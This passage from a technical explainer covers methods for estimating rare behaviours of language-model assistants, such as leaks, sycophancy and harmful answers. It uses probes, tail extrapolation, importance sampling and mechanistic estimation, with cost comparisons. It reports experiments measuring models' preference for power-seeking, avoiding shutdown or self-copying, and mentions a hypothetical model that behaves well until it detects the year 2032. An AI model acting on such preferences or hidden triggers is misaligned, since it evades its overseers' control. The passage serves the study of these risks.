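Calibration also helped the researchers use the forecasts to choose which model should answer each problem, because that choice requires scores that mean the same thing for every model. The correction raised the success rate from 80.8% to 85.0%, and the multilingual probes raised it to 86.6%. The shop would also need comparable scores if it trained a separate probe for each fine-tune and compared their forecasts.

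Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved an estimator between two medical datasets. An estimator trained on cases that the model usually diagnosed correctly was overconfident on a dataset where the model was right only half the time. When they swapped the datasets, the estimator was underconfident. In both directions, it still ranked cases better than the untrained model did.

### Comparison with a model's stated probabilities

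A model can also state a probability in words, and a probe may be better calibrated than that statement. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events using news articles. Their probe estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. On 3,020 test answers, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The two methods distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well (AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities), but the probe's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its answer was correct 70% of the time.

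The difference was larger for two general-purpose models without such forecasting training. The probe's ECE was 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air.

Part of the probes' advantage over stated probabilities in the forecasting tests may come from extra data. The probes were trained on thousands of answers with known outcomes, but the stated probabilities were not corrected using those outcomes. A test on competition mathematics included such a correction. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected probabilities had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better.

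The study also differs from the shop's problem because it predicts events in the world. A probability of 70% means that about seven in ten such answers turn out to be correct, not that the model would give the same answer in seven of ten rollouts. The main probe on Eternis-Forecaster read activations late in the answer. Probes at the end of the prompt ranked answers about equally well, but the study did not include them in its comparison with stated probabilities. Calibration depended on the type of probe. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily ranked answers well but were overconfident.

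### Frequencies from sampling

The share of sampled rollouts that show a behavior is already a frequency under the current configuration, so it needs no correction for the prompts sampled. The judge's errors carry over into that share, and into any probe correction fitted to judged rollouts.

The shares for individual messages can still mislead if the shop selects messages by their results. Suppose it samples ten answers to each false-claim message and labels a message safe if none of the ten endorses the claim. With the original mix of rates, the assistant would endorse the claim in 5.6% of further answers to the messages labeled safe. Most of those messages would have a true rate of 5%, since a message with that rate has a 60% chance of producing no endorsements in ten answers.

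## Estimating very rare behaviors

Correcting a probe's probabilities takes at least a few dozen examples of the behavior, and for a rare behavior the evaluator may have none. Suppose the kitchen shop worries that its assistant will give one customer another customer's home address. If this happens once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers will almost certainly miss it, but a shop that answers a million messages a year should expect about ten leaks.

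### Two kinds of rarity

An average leak rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in two ways. The risk may be spread evenly, so that every message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak. Or it may be concentrated in a few messages. For example, one message in 50,000 might contain an odd combination of order numbers that causes a leak half the time, while all other messages are safe.

The table gives the chance of seeing no leak in three tests, each with 100,000 answers.

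| Test | Diffuse risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 messages, one answer each | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 messages, 100 answers each | 37% | 98% |
| 10 messages, 10,000 answers each | 37% | 99.98% |

If the risk is diffuse, the shop can study it with a handful of messages, though the rare answers are hard to reach. Sampling more answers to the same messages helps very little if the risk is concentrated, because the shop first has to find the rare messages. A filter on incoming messages could stop a concentrated risk but not a diffuse one.

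*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%, which suggests that most of the requests carry a small risk of a harmful answer. Some of this increase may come from errors by the judge that labels answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 will flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer is safe.

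The risk also varied greatly with wording. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording that raised it most.

### Why ordinary probes are weak here

A supervised probe learns from differences between prompts with high and low rates of a behavior. If the risk is diffuse, there are no such differences to learn. If it is concentrated, the training data must include some dangerous messages, but a random sample of 10,000 messages has only an 18% chance of including one. The 6,000 answers the shop sampled for its sycophancy probe have at most a 6% chance of containing an address leak.

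Without positive examples, a logistic probe fits best as its constant b falls without limit, so it forecasts a rate of 0 for everything. The shop could create examples with system prompts that tell the model to leak, or with a fine-tuned model that leaks often. But the probe might then detect only those prompts or that fine-tuned model, like the direction that Fomin and colleagues tested.

Even a probe that caught every dangerous message and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would raise 50 false alarms for each dangerous message it caught. Researchers can find a trait direction using deliberately provoked examples, but they would again need sampled leaks to turn its score into a rate of 1 in 100,000.

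### Extrapolating from the highest rates

Jones and colleagues deal with the lack of examples by measuring a rate for each prompt instead of recording whether the behavior occurred. A message that causes a leak 1 time in 1,000 will probably cause none in a short test, but its rate still gives information about what worse messages might do. The method has four steps.

1. Measure the prompt-level rate p for each of several hundred prompts drawn from the expected use.
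2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with the rate and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The last step works as follows. Among n prompts, the highest score will be roughly the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Call it ψ(n). Setting S(ψ(n)) = 1/n in the line gives −log n = aψ(n) + b, so

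ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and undoing the conversion gives the forecast for the highest rate:

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Because a is negative, the highest rate rises with n. Substituting one formula into the other shows that −log p(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons for expecting the Gumbel shape here, but whether a particular behavior follows it has to be tested empirically.

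Suppose the shop measures leak rates for 1,000 messages and the fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −13.33.

| Number of messages | Highest expected score | Highest expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −1.24 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

The first two rows describe messages the shop has tested, and the last two are forecasts. With this line, each tenfold increase in messages replaces the highest rate with its square root. If the model answers each of the 1,000 messages once, the chance of at least one leak is less than 2%. For 100,000 messages, that chance is roughly three in four.

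### How accurate the extrapolations are

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models, using another model to write requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the tested requests, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. The baseline did worse because its curve depends mostly on ordinary requests, which contain little information about the extreme ones.

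The extrapolations were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A line through only ten points can change a lot from one set of messages to the next, so the shop should repeat the forecast with several sets.

For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The new method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the new method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

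The advantage over the baseline was larger for a related quantity, the share of requests whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. The researchers also used forecasts to choose which of two models should generate test requests under a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, only somewhat better than the 54% from always making the more common choice. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

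One experiment comes close to comparing configurations. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast the highest probability the model would give the undesirable option under any system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no tested system prompt had raised the probability above 50%. Choosing between two options is also very different from what an assistant does in a free conversation.

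### Rates from token probabilities

The researchers calculated most of the rates in these experiments from token probabilities instead of counting answers. They chose a fixed text, ran the model on it once, and multiplied the probabilities the model gave to each token. If the leak always used one exact ten-token sentence, and the model gave each token a probability of 0.1, a single pass would be enough to calculate the rate of 1 in 10 billion.

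Calculating the probability of a specific response falls between counting outputs and reading activations. It uses the model's output probabilities but needs no rollouts, and it can measure rates far too low to estimate by sampling. For a two-option question, the probability of one option is exactly the rate at which the model chooses it on that prompt. For an open-ended question, the probability of one response may be much lower than the rate of the behavior, because the assistant could, for example, reveal an address in thousands of other sentences.

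Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counting the answers that contained a key term. Many, but not all, of the highest rates still followed a straight line. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

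All the tests drew the evaluation prompts and the later prompts from the same population, and none extended the line by more than three orders of magnitude. The method also assumes a smooth progression from mild cases to severe ones. If the rate of the leak is practically zero unless a message contains one exact string, the ten highest rates in a test without that string give no information about the leak.

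### Importance sampling over answers

To use this extrapolation for open answers, the shop needs low prompt-level rates, which are laborious to count. Importance sampling makes the rare answers common and then corrects for having done so. The shop samples from an altered model that leaks more often, and gives each answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If P is the original model's distribution and Q is the altered model's, the rate for prompt x is

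p(x) = E[ J(x, y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ], with y drawn from Q

The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every answer that P could produce.

Suppose the original assistant leaks in 1 of 10,000 answers to a message, and the altered one leaks in 20%. In the simplest case, every leak is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, so each has a weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 contain leaks, and the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 0.0001. Its standard error is about 9% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need over a million answers to match that precision.

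Real savings are much smaller because weights vary. If the original model's leaks often take a form that the altered model rarely produces, answers of that kind will be missing from most samples and will dominate the estimate when they do appear. Angell and colleagues create the altered model with a steering vector, then bring it closer to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities and switching to the original model after the opening tokens. They use a tenth of the dataset to choose one combination of settings for all requests.

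The method matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Besides harmful requests, the researchers tested 20 leading questions for sycophancy and 20 for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. Of the tests of methods for rare behaviors, this one is closest to the shop's problem because the models wrote full answers and a judge scored them.

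The method still covers only single answers from models without written reasoning, on questions the researchers chose for their fair chance of causing the behavior. Each reference count used 10,000 answers, and one of the main comparisons left out requests with a count of zero. The lowest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, therefore had no direct check. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it does not correct the judge's errors.

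Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast risk on new requests. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of tested requests exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. These forecasts agreed well with the results on held-out requests. However, the researchers split 7,725 rewordings at random, so rewordings of the same request must have ended up on both sides of the split. Forecasting for entirely new requests would be harder.

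In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They pause at intervals and shift more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, with small models and modern large ones, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. For the shop, a partial answer that has begun to discuss someone else's order would get more continuations than one explaining how to clean a blender.

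### Searching for rare inputs, or extrapolating from activations

None of this finds the one message in 50,000 that causes a leak. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate that problem by setting the temperature to 0, so that every input either always produces the behavior or never does. Their work is the starting point for estimating very low rates from activations.

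The researchers used transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight sources, such as English words or tokens from Python code, with each token drawn independently. The behavior to be estimated was the model outputting a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then selected 256 target tokens per source with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find no instances of the target output.

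Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely, and weight each input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Both choose the altered distribution using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input token would raise the target's score. One method adjusts each position separately, while the other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

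The other two methods don't need to find a single input that produces the target. They fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculate how much of it lies in the region where the target would win. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more elaborate one, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the activations just before the output:

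1. Record the activation for each of n ordinary inputs.
2. Split each activation into a component along one direction that favors the target, and a remainder uncorrelated with that component.
3. Combine every component with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations from n real ones.
4. Count the share of artificial activations for which the target has the highest score.

With 65,536 real activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A sorting trick makes it possible to count them without constructing each one.

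Both versions of importance sampling gave better estimates than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve method. All four were more accurate than ordinary sampling, though the bell curve method only barely. The version of importance sampling that adjusts positions separately worked better on smaller models, and the version that uses a random walk worked better on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

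Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because importance sampling requires finding an example of the behavior, which sometimes nobody can do. Their example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives each a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a more worrying example, a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

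These arguments support developing such methods, but they don't show that the methods already work on assistants. A random string of words hardly resembles a customer's message, and an address leak is longer than a single token. Wu and Hilton also note that single tokens are an unrealistic concern because a filter could block them.

### Bias, zeros and the choice of score

Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent, and its estimate can be wrong if they are not. Suppose the shop's leak requires both an angry tone and a mention of someone else's order. In 1,000 messages, each feature occurs ten times, but never in the same message. Pairing every message's tone with every message's content gives a million combinations, 100 of which have both features, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The true rate is 1 in 2,000 if anger is five times as common among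 messages that mention someone else's order as it is overall, and 1 in 50,000 if it is a fifth as common. A sample of 1,000 messages is too small to distinguish these rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models, sources and range of probabilities, and found that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The method makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, especially in their extreme values. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero.

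Their alternative works in activation space and breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten together have a probability of one in a million. The procedure has four parts.

1. Fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, allowing for more extreme values than a bell curve would, and draw a large set of activations from it.
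2. Score each one by how far the target token is from having the highest output score.
3. Discard the activations below a threshold, replace them with copies of the survivors, and move the copies around at random without letting any fall back below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target wins, then multiply the shares that survived each step.

This gave less biased estimates, but with large errors for individual tokens. Across the methods and models, the spread of errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The new method still has part of the independence problem, because its fitted distribution treats the coordinates of the activation as independent after rescaling. The method can also generate activations that no actual text would produce.

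Whether the new method beats the old one depends on how the evaluator scores errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate f is

p/f − log(p/f) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator who needs a rare-event estimate doesn't have.

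Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stays finite:

loss = ∫ from p to f of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss at zero, and α sets the relative penalty for underestimates. At α = 2 with ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets almost the same penalty as one ten times too high. With that setting, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate, which protects it from the larger penalty for underestimates.

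The shop would have to decide which error is worse. Before release, underestimating the leak rate is probably worse than a false alarm, so a method that errs upward has some appeal. A less biased estimate would be better for deciding how many people to hire to review answers.

The ground-truth probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. That is small compared with the methods' errors, but it makes differences on the rarest tokens hard to interpret. Like the earlier study, the benchmark uses single-token behavior and independent input tokens, so it is equally unlike a customer conversation.

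### Estimating outputs without running inputs

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has the more ambitious goal of calculating a network's average output, or the probability of a rare output, from the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ attempts.

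The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that something similar is possible for every network. For each type of network M, there should be an estimator G, and for each setting of the network's weights there should be an explanation of its structure, no longer than roughly the weights themselves. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator should take no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error should satisfy

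(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 runs.

As stated, the principle could be satisfied by an explanation that simply contains the answer. To prevent this, the researchers give the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and require the estimates to be accurate on average over contexts. For the shop, this would be like asking for the leak rate under many different system prompts, too many for the explanation to list the answers in advance.

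The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the output from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. The center has no formal definition of the term but gives an example. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect the same output on other inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count a 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep its original estimate of 0 for the rest.

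The principle rests on an unproven intuition that if a network's average output differs from the result of a simple calculation by more than chance would explain, something in the network's structure causes the difference, and an explanation can point to that structure. In the worst case, the center expects its methods only to match sampling. It hopes that methods that never do worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

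### The result for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the center (2026) proved a version of this for untrained networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each number. The weights were random, and the inputs followed a bell curve.

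Calculation can be more accurate than sampling. Suppose a unit receives a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution and outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives its exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.06.

For a whole network, the method passes a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and further numbers that describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method can compute exactly how each weight matrix changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the effect of the simple functions between the matrices. The approximation improves as the method tracks more cumulants. The estimate is the output's first cumulant, which is its mean.

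For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, the researchers proved that the method's computing time grows as n/ε², where n is the number of units per layer. Sampling takes n²/ε², so the advantage grows with the network's width. The proof covers networks whose simple functions are polynomials, but the experiments used the function from the example above. With 256 units per layer, the best versions needed roughly 1,000 times less computation than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimized programs often took longer to run than sampling.

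The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers made the network output 1 only when a final value exceeded 3, and compared the method with sampling 5,695 inputs, which took about the same computation. Sampling that few inputs is useless for estimating probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The new method's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that (about 1 in 570,000), and it beat all the baselines until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

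### Objections about trained networks

Nobody would want to forecast a random network's behavior, so the result matters mainly if it extends to trained networks. The method relies on activations staying close to a bell curve and on only the simplest departures from it mattering. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that training can make specific, more complicated departures important. It proposes building up advice during training about which departures to track, and updating that advice at every training step. The center compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

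There is reason to take that warning seriously. The shop's assistant would have billions of parameters, while Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters that are still hard to explain fully.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In June 2026, a public contest to improve on the center's estimators opened its first phase with random 32-layer networks. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reports that a carefully balanced form of sampling had an official error 23 times lower than an analytic method that tracks only means and covariances. In the entrant's own tests, even plain sampling beat the analytic method by a factor of seven. The analytic method was simpler than the center's best, but its errors show how approximation errors can build up over many layers. For a later phase with 16 layers, *Complementary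 Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that combines 75% calculation with 25% sampling and reduces the baseline error by a quarter.

Another objection concerns the goal itself. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, argues that some patterns in a network have no explanation worth finding, which makes it unclear which patterns the estimator must account for. A researcher who has since returned to the center replied in 2026 that its answers to most such questions are now clearer and easier to falsify, but acknowledged that they may not be more comforting.

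The calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem, and the shop knows its customers' messages only through examples. Angry customers, for instance, may be more likely to mention someone else's order. A perfect analysis of the assistant's weights could establish that this combination causes a leak, but the shop would still have to estimate from its messages how often customers send such messages.

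## Comparing costs and combining the two methods

If a behavior is common enough to show up in an ordinary-sized test, the kitchen shop can use either sampling or a trained probe. The probe saves money only if the shop uses it often enough to recover the cost of its training labels.

### The cost of one test

To compare costs, Lugoloobi and colleagues used a commercial host's prices for gpt-oss-20b, which were $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on this model, the store policies make each prompt 3,000 tokens long, and the judge is a larger model priced at ten times these rates.

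| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 3,000 | 0 | $0.00021 |
| Writing the answer | 0 | 300 | $0.00009 |
| Judging the answer | 3,500 | 100 | $0.00275 |

A test with 1,000 judged answers costs $3.05, and forecasting the rates for the same 1,000 messages costs $0.21. Most of the saving comes from skipping the judge, which accounts for 90% of the sampling cost. Generation would account for a larger share with a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

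Saving $2.84 would not pay for the time an engineer spends building the probe. But if each rollout is a long task costing a dollar, or if a person has to judge every answer, the same test costs $1,000 or more, and the probe could be worth building.

Reading activations also requires the model's weights and suitable software. Most tools for reading activations are made for offline research and do not run inside the software that handles live traffic (Khatri, 2026, *Undercurrent*). Khatri's open-source library adds this ability to vLLM, a widely used serving program. A probe can run either before each new token, so that it can stop an answer, or alongside generation without delaying it.

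### The break-even number of configurations

Let F be the cost of preparing the probe, s the cost of testing one configuration by sampling, and d the cost of forecasting for one configuration. Over C configurations, sampling costs Cs and the probe costs F + Cd. The two are equal at

C = F / (s − d)

The shop planned to use 20 system prompts and 200 messages for its test on held-out configurations. Ten rollouts for each combination give 40,000 judged answers, which cost $122. Dividing $122 by $2.84 gives about 43, so the probe pays for itself at the 43rd new configuration.

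When generation and judging account for most of the cost, the break-even number is roughly the number of training rollouts divided by the number of rollouts in one test, which here is 40,000 / 1,000, or 40. Longer answers barely change this number because they raise the costs of training labels and tests by about the same proportion.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures that show this. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and want to know how each would score on benchmarks. The researchers trained probes to predict a checkpoint's success rate on each question from its activations, then reused the probes on later checkpoints. They used base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions of OLMo 3.

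| Model | Collecting labels | Training the probe | Speedup per evaluation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | about 12 evaluations |
| Instruct | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 evaluations |
| Reasoning | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 evaluations |

The speedup grows fifteenfold from the first row to the last, but the break-even number only falls from about 12 to 9. (The researchers give the last two break-even numbers, and the first follows from their timings of 0.78 hours for a full evaluation and 0.05 hours for the probe.)

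These calculations assume that the probe works on new configurations without new labels. If the shop needs L′ new judged answers for each configuration, the break-even number becomes roughly 40,000 / (1,000 − L′). With 200 new answers it rises to 50, and with 1,000 the probe never breaks even. In the study of success probes in ten languages, 1,050 answers per language (five for each of 210 prompts) removed most of the calibration error that came from training only in English. If the shop collected that many answers for a new system prompt, their average would give the configuration-level rate with a standard error of about 1.6 points, without a probe.

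Success probes transferred between checkpoints. A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one. The probe had to be a small transformer that read every layer, since linear probes averaged only 0.58 on the checkpoint where the researchers compared the designs. Successive checkpoints of one training run may also be more alike than one model given two system prompts with opposite instructions.

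Liu and colleagues suggest reducing the preparation by training the probe on the same questions it will later be used on. If only the checkpoint changes, it does no harm for the probe to memorize the questions. The shop could do the same with a fixed set of customer messages, as long as it still tested the probe on held-out system prompts.

### How many rollouts a forecast is worth

A break-even number is meaningful only if the forecast is as accurate as the test it replaces. One way to put both methods on the same scale is to ask how many rollouts would give the same expected squared error. Setting the sampling variance for one prompt, p(1 − p)/K, equal to the square of the probe's error e gives

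K = p(1 − p) / e²

With a true rate of 0.30 and an error of 0.15, K is 0.21 / 0.0225, or about nine rollouts.

| True rate | Error of 0.05 | Error of 0.10 | Error of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 84 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 25 | 11 |

The same error is worth fewer rollouts at low rates, because sampling is more precise there in absolute terms.

The formula uses root-mean-square error, but Kortukov and colleagues report mean absolute error. If errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 0.15 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.19, which is only as accurate as sampling six rollouts when the true rate is 0.30. However, noise in the sampled labels inflates the measured error. If the 0.15 was measured against shares from ten rollouts, subtracting that noise raises the equivalent number of rollouts to about 15.

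Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, directly measured how many samples a probe's forecast can replace. They gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and trained probes to predict the distribution of the next number it would write. The probes' error was comparable to that of an estimate from 20 to 25 samples. The training labels came from 100 samples for each of the roughly 66,000 series in the combined dataset, or about 6.6 million samples. If each forecast replaces 20 to 25 samples, the probe has to make roughly 300,000 forecasts to save as many samples as its labels required.

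### Errors that averaging does not remove

It would be a mistake to conclude that a probe worth nine rollouts per message is worth 9,000 rollouts over 1,000 messages. Sampling errors are independent, so they shrink as the shop adds messages. A probe's errors have a shared part, the bias b, which remains however many messages the shop averages over. With N messages, the expected squared error of the average forecast is

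b² + Var(f)/N

where Var(f) is the variance of the forecasts across messages. For a large N only b² is left, and the whole set of forecasts is worth about r(1 − r)/b² rollouts, each on a different message. If the assistant endorses 18% of false claims and the forecasts are 3 points too high on average, that is 164 rollouts. Even a million messages would not make the forecasts worth more.

Liu and colleagues show how much this can change between configurations. They damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, then compared the probe's average forecast with the model's actual score on about 17,500 test questions.

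| Checkpoint | Actual score | Forecast | Equivalent number of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | about 750 |
| With stronger noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | about 8 |

The last column is calculated with the formula above. The damaged model's score fell by 21 points but the forecast fell by only 6, although the probe still ranked questions nearly as well as before (AUROC of 0.76, down from 0.79). The researchers see the probe as a low-compute warning signal for serious damage, and its forecast did move in the right direction. But eight random questions would have measured the damaged model's score about as accurately as the probe did.

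### Correcting the forecasts with a small sample

The shop can remove the bias by sampling a few answers under the new configuration and comparing them with the forecasts. Statisticians have long used this idea under the name of control variates. In its recent form, prediction-powered inference, it combines many inexpensive predictions with a small set of true labels. Let f(x) be the forecast for message x. The shop computes forecasts for N messages and draws one judged rollout y for each of n others. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

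r̂ = (λ/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ − λ f(xᵢ) ]

The first term averages the forecasts, and the second corrects that average using the sampled messages. The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the forecasts, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the forecasts are badly wrong. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the predictor's training data must not overlap with either set of messages.

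The variance is

Var(r̂) = λ² Var(f)/N + Var(y − λf)/n

and it is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f) / [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)]. With that choice,

Var(r̂) = [Var(y)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and individual outcomes. With the best λ, the variance is therefore never larger than that of sampling alone.

Take the probe that the shop corrected for "keep customers happy" and then applied to "be polite, but correct mistakes". Its forecasts average 18%, but the true rate has fallen to 6.4%. The shop computes forecasts for 20,000 messages and samples answers to 500 others, of which 32 endorse the claim. The forecasts for those 500 happen to average 18.4%, so the sample contains slightly more risky messages than usual. With λ = 0.42, the estimate is

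0.42 × 0.180 + 0.064 − 0.42 × 0.184 = 0.062

which lowers the sampled rate a little to allow for the unlucky draw. The table compares the expected results.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | 18.0% | 0.1 |
| 500 rollouts alone | 6.4% | 1.10 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 6.4% | 1.14 |
| Combined, λ = 0.42 | 6.4% | 1.04 |
| Combined, using perfect forecasts | 6.4% | 1.04 |

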